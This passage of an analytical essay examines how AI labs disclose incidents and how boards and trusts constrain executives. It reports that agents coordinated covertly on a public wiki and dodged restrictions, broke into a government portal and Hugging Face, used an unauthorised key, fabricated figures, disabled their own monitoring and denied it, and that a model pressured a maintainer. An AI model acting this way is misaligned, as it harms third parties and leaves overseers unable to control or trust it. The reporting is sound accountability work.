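Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, so the study may have measured their expectations.

This objection is serious because participants knew they had given up Facebook. But the result was plausible. In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and three other economists published the same year, people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier. If Meta doubted its own study, it could have run a better one, and it had more users to study than anyone else. The plaintiffs chose which messages to quote, so the full record may show more follow-up than the filing does.

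In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and ordered them to pay $3 million, with punitive damages still to come. The verdict concerned the products, so it doesn't settle whether Meta suppressed research. But lawyers at other technology companies will have noticed how useful internal documents are to plaintiffs. Some will conclude that their company should fix the problems its researchers find, and others that it should employ fewer researchers.

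### From social media to AI labs

Meta's case is most relevant to research on how chatbots affect the people who use them. An AI lab studying whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would use similar methods, might get a similar answer, and would face similar lawsuits. Fixing the problem could also reduce usage, which worried OpenAI after it made ChatGPT safer. Only the company can compare millions of conversations with what those users did next, so if it doesn't do the study, nobody else can do an equally good one.

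The comparison with Meta is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. Once Heron is on sale, a university or a rival can pay for access and ask it about pathogens, so a lab that hides a bad result risks someone else publishing it. Labs have also promised in their safety frameworks to run particular tests, whereas Meta never published a list of studies it would do on teenagers. Outsiders can at least notice when a promised test is missing, unless the lab uses the model only internally.

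Meta's motives also differed from those of a lab seeking investment. It earns its money from advertising and was already one of the most profitable companies in the world when it cancelled Project Mercury. The case therefore provides evidence about reputation and legal risk, but very little about investors.

Nobody has published a comparable set of internal messages from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind about research they decided not to do. That is only weak evidence that no such messages exist, because they can take many years to come out. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, while Facebook was 17 years old when Haugen leaked its research. It then took another four years of lawsuits before a judge read what the lawyers had told Facebook's researchers.

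## How labs decide whether to disclose an incident

A lab can avoid an unwelcome test result by not running the test. It has less control over incidents, in which a model does something unauthorised that nobody was looking for, sometimes affecting people outside the company. Once the lab finds out, it has to decide whom to tell and how soon.

Three times in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to disclose an incident. In each case its agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had used other people's websites or systems in ways that nobody had asked for. OpenAI announced one incident within about a day, but the public learned of the other two from a news agency and a prime minister. The three incidents are good to compare because they involved the same company, the same executives and similar agents.

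### Three incidents in one summer

| | German wiki | Australian Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Used a public website as a message board | Broke into a government statistics site | Broke into a platform for sharing AI models |
| When it happened | 24 May to 2 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | July |
| When OpenAI knew | Weeks before 4 September, according to insiders | By 12 August | 19 July |
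| When OpenAI told the victim | Unclear | 10 September | Immediately, by its own account |
| When the public found out | 4 September, from a news story | 24 September, from the prime minister | The next day, from OpenAI |

It is hardest to establish what OpenAI knew about the wiki, a dormant site for German programmers that any visitor could edit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents, which were working on timed research questions, left one another answers on the site, making about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, which would mean somebody there had noticed the edits, but the test may simply have ended.

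Reuters revealed the incident in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier. The outside researchers who uncovered the agents' edits to the site also found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited it afterwards. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

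The Medicare dates are more certain because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal 84 days after the breach, so the company took up to 55 days to discover what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

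OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach much faster, but a lab that discloses an incident quickly can still be slow to admit that it could have prevented it. OpenAI's first announcement left a lot out. More than five weeks later, it published a technical report acknowledging that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two employees had also warned executives about poor monitoring.

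### Why OpenAI announced one incident and not another

On 5 September, the day after the Reuters story, OpenAI said it had followed its normal routine for security incidents because the Hugging Face break-in had affected the security of OpenAI and other organisations. It said it had contacted Hugging Face and told the public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement.

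OpenAI had classed the wiki incident as misalignment, which means behaviour that doesn't match a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. It had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards. It had already reported some early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and it considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared".

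Hugging Face also had its own computers to examine and its own press contacts, so OpenAI couldn't have kept that break-in quiet without its cooperation. The wiki's volunteer moderator, by contrast, mistook the agents' messages for spam. OpenAI's quick announcement in July is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it first appears.

Reuters' sources gave a less flattering account. The two people said officials had kept the wiki incident secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Their claim is only about timing, but it clearly suggests that officials wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Four people also said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

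The second allegation is more serious because it concerns what OpenAI investigated as well as what it announced. A spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison calls this denial specific and quite narrow. It covers the lawyers but not anyone else who may have objected, and it refers to one incident, while the sources described a pattern. The spokesperson added that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on it. That may be true, but OpenAI could have published a separate report.

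Six other cases, which OpenAI published together on 16 September, help to test the two explanations. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered them. It found at least three on 25 May, including one in which a model used somebody else's access key without permission and then made up the figures it couldn't find. OpenAI had therefore known about these cases for 55 days before it discovered the Hugging Face attack. A habit of treating misalignment as research can explain that delay, but the scandal can't.

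OpenAI published them another 59 days later. During that time the whole industry was discussing what OpenAI's agents had done on the internet, so executives could hardly have thought that only researchers would be interested in similar cases. Reuters' account is therefore more convincing for those weeks. Both explanations may be partly right, since a company that already has a slow routine for one kind of problem has a ready reason for delay when publicity becomes inconvenient.

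### What the label decides

Suppose an agent running on Heron leaves notes for other agents on a public website during a test. The lab could reasonably call this a research finding, a security incident or a product fault.

| Label | Who takes charge | How the public is likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Research finding | Researchers | From a paper or the next system card, perhaps months later |
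| Security incident | Security staff and lawyers | From a notice, after the lab has told the victim |
| Product fault | The product team | From using the product, then from the lab's explanation |

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a product fault, and the company explained it publicly within about a week because users were already complaining. A lab can wait much longer to disclose a research finding about an unreleased model, because no public users are complaining about it.

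An incident's label can also determine whether the lab has a deadline for reporting it. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) compares the incident with the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report certain other serious harms, but the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either category. These reports go to officials, so a company can meet the deadline without telling the public anything.

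Experts disagreed about how to classify the wiki incident. The agents had shared ways of getting around OpenAI's restrictions, made backup copies when the moderator deleted their pages, and tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the tampering amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this. If Olejnik was right, the company should have followed its security procedure and contacted the site's owner immediately.

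Someone at the lab has to label an incident early, when the lab knows least about what happened. A lawyer or communications staff member may prefer a label with no disclosure deadline, and can usually find an honest argument for it. The lab can then follow its own procedure and still publish nothing for months.

The Medicare breach shows that a label can mislead the victim too. OpenAI's agent had already got in through a flaw in the portal when the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, about a "security vulnerability". A security researcher who had only spotted a flaw would send much the same email, and it would have suited OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later.

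OpenAI disclosed in the email that the model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing. A careful reader could recognize from this that there had been a breach. But officials first had to check whether the vulnerability was real, and then rated the incident as "low" impact. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

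By then the agency wanted secrecy as well. Its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. OpenAI was therefore solely responsible for the public not knowing during the 29 days before 10 September, but shared that responsibility with the agency from then until 24 September.

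### Deadlines of six and twelve business days

OpenAI published the six cases on 16 September alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it had several cases to report together, or had added them to the system card for a new model.

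Under OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to do so. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) notes that an incident doesn't need to have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern to qualify for publication. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks.

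| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | No fixed timetable |

Under these targets, counted from the day of discovery, OpenAI would have had to publish the cases it found on 25 May by 2 June, or by 10 June if they needed a minor investigation. It published them on 16 September. If OpenAI keeps to the targets, outsiders will hear about simple cases months earlier than before. The targets can't speed up disclosure of cases the company hasn't noticed, and the oldest of the six dated from October 2025.

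OpenAI's most serious incidents have the loosest deadline for disclosure. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into the category for complex investigations involving outsiders, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. That category has no fixed publication date, even though OpenAI disclosed the break-in faster than any other incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the Medicare breach was missing from the six reports because it was in the same category, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month.

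A slow track makes sense because other people could have used the hole in the Medicare portal if OpenAI had described it before the agency closed it. OpenAI does intend to publish an initial notice on such cases "as soon as possible". But the risk of misuse doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who can't close a hole without knowing about it. In Australia, a deadline of a few days for private notice would have made more difference than any deadline for publication.

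By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it disclosed that agents had weakened part of its monitoring system (Rao, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that one of the agents then falsely denied it, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have wanted an explanation first, so publishing without one is fairly good evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI does.

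OpenAI warned that its first six reports don't show how often its models misbehave, and the full set of 19 doesn't either. Outsiders also don't know how many cases employees flagged. The published cases could be most of 25 or a small selection that OpenAI's staff picked from 500. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty without revealing any secrets by publishing the number of cases on each track.

### Anthropic's account of a test that it didn't run

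In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that British government researchers were among those who had disclosed such incidents by 10 August.

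Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, in October. It called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", though it could easily have used a milder phrase. It also noted that the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Readers need these details to judge what customers might experience, but they also make the product look safer.

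They also have a source besides Anthropic, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published in the same month. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

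Anthropic treated the incident as a question about alignment, much as OpenAI did with the wiki, and still published a detailed report. A lab can therefore classify an incident as research and still disclose it. But a government institute already had the records, so Anthropic was choosing how to describe the incident rather than whether to reveal it. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it published a notice about incidents that occurred while outside testers were evaluating its models.

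Both companies' records look worse when no outsider is involved. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. Anthropic's admission that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months is better evidence of its candour, because outsiders would have struggled to discover that.

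### What candour and silence cost

A lab that discloses an incident pays a cost, D, in bad headlines and possible lawsuits. If it keeps quiet and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays D anyway, plus an extra cost, T, because people now trust it less. With q as the chance of discovery, silence is cheaper on average when:

q × (D + T) < D

or, rearranged, when q is below D / (D + T). If disclosure costs $20 million and the loss of trust another $60 million, a lab that cares only about money will keep quiet when the chance of discovery is below 25%.

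Willison couldn't see why OpenAI would cover up the wiki incident when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. In terms of the formula, q was obviously high. It may have seemed lower in July, when the edits had been online for weeks and no outsider had publicly connected them with OpenAI. But the researchers who later made the connection had gone looking for rogue agents because of the Hugging Face attack. Once one incident is public, people are more likely to discover others.

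The same thing happened in September. Within hours of the Reuters story, an independent researcher in Germany was following it up, and volunteers kept finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters that he had counted 18. OpenAI then had to answer questions about each discovery at times it did not choose. Nolan (2026) reports that some experts called for rules requiring companies to disclose such incidents.

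OpenAI's delay in reporting a small breach of an Australian health department website turned it into a diplomatic problem. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive", according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach, and announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. Altman reportedly conceded that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch". Reporting the breach promptly would have spared OpenAI only part of the trouble, because ministers were also angry about the break-in itself, and possible charges would concern the break-in rather than the late email.

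Some observers praised OpenAI for its frankness about Hugging Face, but the disclosure also drew criticism. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," said David Krueger, an AI professor and founder of the campaign group Evitable, Common Dreams reports.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI can still contest the allegations, but they concern the incident that it disclosed fastest and explained most fully. OpenAI's own August report lists missed warning signs, so anyone trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable would want to read it.

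A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that the safest choice is to announce an incident quickly and say little about its causes. That would protect the lab in court, but other developers would learn almost nothing about how to prevent the same fault. Saying nothing probably wouldn't have saved OpenAI from the lawsuit, since Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself.

Silence can also postpone the costs. If a lab discloses an incident, the headlines and first legal letters come within days. If it keeps quiet and is found out, the full cost may come a year later, after a funding round or stock market listing and under a different chief executive. An executive who gives such distant costs only half their weight would count the $80 million cost of being found out as $40 million. Silence would then look cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%, instead of 25%.

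## Whether boards and trusts can resist investors

The executives who decide when to launch a model or disclose an incident answer to a board of directors, which can overrule or replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic both structured their boards unusually because their founders expected investors to want things that might be bad for everyone else.

Suppose Heron's testers ask for another month and the chief executive refuses. The directors can't side with the testers unless somebody tells them about the disagreement. They also need the legal power to delay the launch, and legal duties that let them give up profit for safety. That power is of little use if they back down within a week under pressure. Staff may threaten to leave, investors may withhold the next payment, and the company that supplies the computers may offer the chief executive a job.

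### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They therefore had about as much legal authority to put safety first as directors can have, but they relied on executives to tell them what was happening at the company.

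Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, which is a fairly innocent explanation for not telling the board. But it became the most important launch in the company's history, and directors who learn of a product only after its release can't ask beforehand how it was tested.

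More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Courthouse News reports that Toner said in a video deposition that OpenAI gave safety less priority once it included a for-profit company. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. She had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined the board in 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Toner also said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026).

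Toner and McCauley lost their seats after trying to remove Altman, so they have a reason to justify what they did. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was also a director, and he is a more interesting witness because he later changed sides. He said in his deposition that he had compiled a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, much of it from material Mira Murati gave him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had reason to choose the passages that hurt him most.

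The memo suggests that the board learned about its chief executive largely from his own deputies, in secret. A board that relies on deputies in this way loses its witnesses if they change their minds.

### Altman's objection to Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals. Any company can promise to be careful, so outsiders learn very little from the promise. A company that gives up revenue to be careful is more believable, because a careless company wouldn't give it up. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude to avoid adding to AI hype, and contrasts this with the rush that ChatGPT's release set off among competitors.

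The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. He told colleagues that it could harm OpenAI while a US regulator was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. OpenAI's leaders then discussed whether to remove her from the board.

Altman's complaint was partly reasonable, because a regulator could have quoted the paper and most companies expect directors to criticize them in private. But Toner was one of the few people whose job was to judge whether OpenAI was being careless. If directors can lose their seats for saying in public that a competitor behaved better, the remaining directors may become more cautious about criticizing the company in private too.

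### Five days in November 2023

Four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman on a Friday. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave almost no details.

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | The board dismisses Altman and puts Murati in charge for the time being. Greg Brockman, the president, resigns |
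| 19 | Talks about Altman's return fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch |
| 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to join them |
| 21 | The board agrees to take Altman back |

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it heard about Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. It could influence the outcome without a vote because it supplied OpenAI's computers, already had rights to the technology, and could afford to hire all of OpenAI's employees. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* includes a description of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as "instrumental" both in Altman's reinstatement and in the choice of a new board. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, instead called Microsoft a partner.

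OpenAI's nonprofit board could in theory have done without Microsoft. The Mendocino Voice reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, accepted at the trial that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she was right, the directors could have continued with a much smaller lab, though they would still have needed some staff.

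More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter demanding that the board resign. At the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Suppose an employee has $2 million of shares to sell, and she thinks the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns and a 40% chance if he doesn't. His return is then worth $1 million to her on average (0.9 × $2 million minus 0.4 × $2 million), even if she suspects the board was right about him. Signing also becomes safer as more colleagues sign, because a company can't punish nearly all of its staff.

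Nobody knows how many employees signed for the money. Many liked Altman or feared for their jobs, and many were angry that the directors wouldn't explain themselves. Outside lawyers later reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal and that the dispute wasn't about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI didn't publish the full review.

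The crisis is therefore good evidence that funders and staff can defeat a board that has complete legal authority, but it doesn't show whether they would do so in a dispute over safety. The directors also made it easy for them. If the board had published Sutskever's evidence on the first day, fewer people might have signed.

Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. Musk's lawsuit didn't change the result. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

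### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI (2024) announced in May that its new board had formed a safety and security committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the committee's four leaders, so he was helping to oversee himself. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

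OpenAI then reorganised the whole company in October 2025, as SoftBank's funding terms had encouraged. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI could go ahead only after satisfying the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In return, it promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations, according to Fortune (2025).

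Delaware's attorney general listed more specific terms. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model is within the limits of OpenAI's own safety framework, but Altman can approve a launch without the committee's permission.

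The committee should also be better informed than the directors were in 2022. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information the board gets about safety decisions.

Fortune reports that the other three members of the committee sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation. They might therefore discuss next quarter's revenue as directors of the company, then decide as committee members whether to block the product expected to bring it in. The foundation also has a financial interest in these decisions. It received about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion at the time, which it intends to spend on good causes. If the committee stops an important launch, the stake loses value and the foundation has less to spend.

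No public evidence shows that the committee has ever used its veto. Kolter declined to say in 2025 whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but its head of safety systems explained the decision, and executives may well have made it themselves. A veto can also work without anyone using it, if executives delay a model because they expect the committee to object.

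In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The foundation says he is one of its directors but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

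Christiano has warned of a real risk that people will soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). By the reasoning in Toner's paper, appointing him is a fairly costly signal, because he could badly embarrass OpenAI by resigning. But OpenAI announced the appointment days after the news about the German wiki, when it badly needed a respected name. It had also promised Delaware that within a year of the reorganisation, at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the first such director, and Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the deadline.

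OpenAI still depends on staff who own shares and on partners who supply computing power, so they could again force a reversal, as they did in 2023. But blocking the release of one model would provoke them much less than dismissing the chief executive. Customers would keep the old model, employees would keep their shares, and nobody would have to choose between two leaders. The committee's power is narrower than the old board's, which may make it easier to use.

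### Anthropic's five classes of shares

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, TIME reports. The company's 2026 prospectus shows how it has divided power since then.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on ordinary matters | Yes |
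| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company for the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% on ordinary matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

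NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The buyer would therefore generally gain votes that Google and Amazon can't cast while they hold the shares.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders decide the other three because they hold 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders can vote for those seats but can't change the outcome.

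Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Dario Amodei therefore needs three other founders to agree, one of whom could be his sister Daniela, the company's president. Four founders can decide any ordinary vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The founders also own Class A shares, so outside investors have less than the remaining 49.9% of the votes.

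Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that the arrangement could lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The argument for the arrangement is that if Anthropic wanted to hold a model back for six months, no fund manager could replace the directors for agreeing to it. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Musk holds most of it alone.

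According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's Class F share disappears once most of the founders have left, and the board splits into three groups, each elected for three years. Only two or three seats would be up for election in any year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to win four seats.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value Anthropic less because of its public benefit status. But the company sold its shares in November at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, and they ended their first day 17% higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Either investors don't mind giving up control, or they expect the founders to pursue growth without pressure from shareholders.

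Keeping outside investors from controlling the company doesn't remove the financial interest that the founders share with them. Each founder owned roughly 243 million Class A shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

Protection from investor pressure can also block investors who want more caution. The Straits Times notes that Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about that issue.

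To thezvi, the directors make the trust look like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee partly supports this view. KSL names Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members. Narasimhan knows far more than most people about testing a dangerous product before selling it, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they probably rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results.

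Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. If they wanted Anthropic to withhold a model and Amodei refused, they would have to replace their four directors with people who agreed, and the new majority could then overrule or dismiss him. The trustees need all four seats for a majority on the board of seven, and thezvi notes that one of those seats is more complicated than the others.

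The founders couldn't remove those directors in an ordinary vote, because their 50.1% doesn't apply to the trust's seats. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most weight to employees who won't keep the money from their pledged shares, although they may still want their charities to get as much as possible.

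Some way of overruling the trustees is sensible, because five unelected people could make a terrible decision about one of the world's most valuable companies. As Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, large enough majorities of shareholders could already change its powers without the trustees' consent. The founders and employees are a better choice than Google and Amazon to overrule the trustees, at least if the aim is to resist investors.

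But Anthropic's employees are also the people most likely to side with a popular chief executive. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Altman back, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal vote. They would also have money at stake. Anthropic let them sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but like most existing shareholders, they have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A fight between the trust and the founders during those months could cut the value of nearly everything the employees own.

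The trust also generally sees a risk report only after executives have approved it, so to act on any objection it would have to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

Google and Amazon have influence over Anthropic without having votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Its cash would get it through one bad year. After that, the directors would have to find more money, and a supplier that is also a large shareholder could decide whether to give Anthropic more time to pay.

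No public evidence shows that the trust has ever opposed the founders over a model. They may agree, or they may settle their disagreements in private. The design therefore remains untested in the situation it exists for.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders wanted similar protection after selling the lab to Google in 2014. Google had promised them it wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, describes how they then tried for years to get a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused.

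DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with once they had sold the company to Google. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, Google was covering the losses, and even under an independent board the company could not have trained large models without Google's computers.

Hassabis told Mallaby he had come to believe that "safety isn't about governance structures". He said a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and nobody could draw the right lines years in advance. He decided to earn Google's trust instead, so that he could take part in the decision when a safety question came up. His doubt about boards fits OpenAI's crisis quite well. But a trusted executive faces the same pressure as a board, and also depends on the company for a salary and answers to a boss.

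Google's work with the military later tested this approach. Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles of that year ruled out work on weapons. Google removed that ban in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In April 2026 the company signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

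A research scientist who left DeepMind over the agreement has described how he tried to prevent it. He collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-person review body. Executives could have overruled the body, but they would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. The researcher says they never did so before Google signed.

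He acknowledges that he left out most private conversations, so readers can't check how hard anyone argued in private. As contrary evidence, he mentions that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. Hassabis has defended the change of policy by saying that the world has become more dangerous, that AI companies need to work with governments, and that Google still requires the benefits to substantially outweigh the harm.

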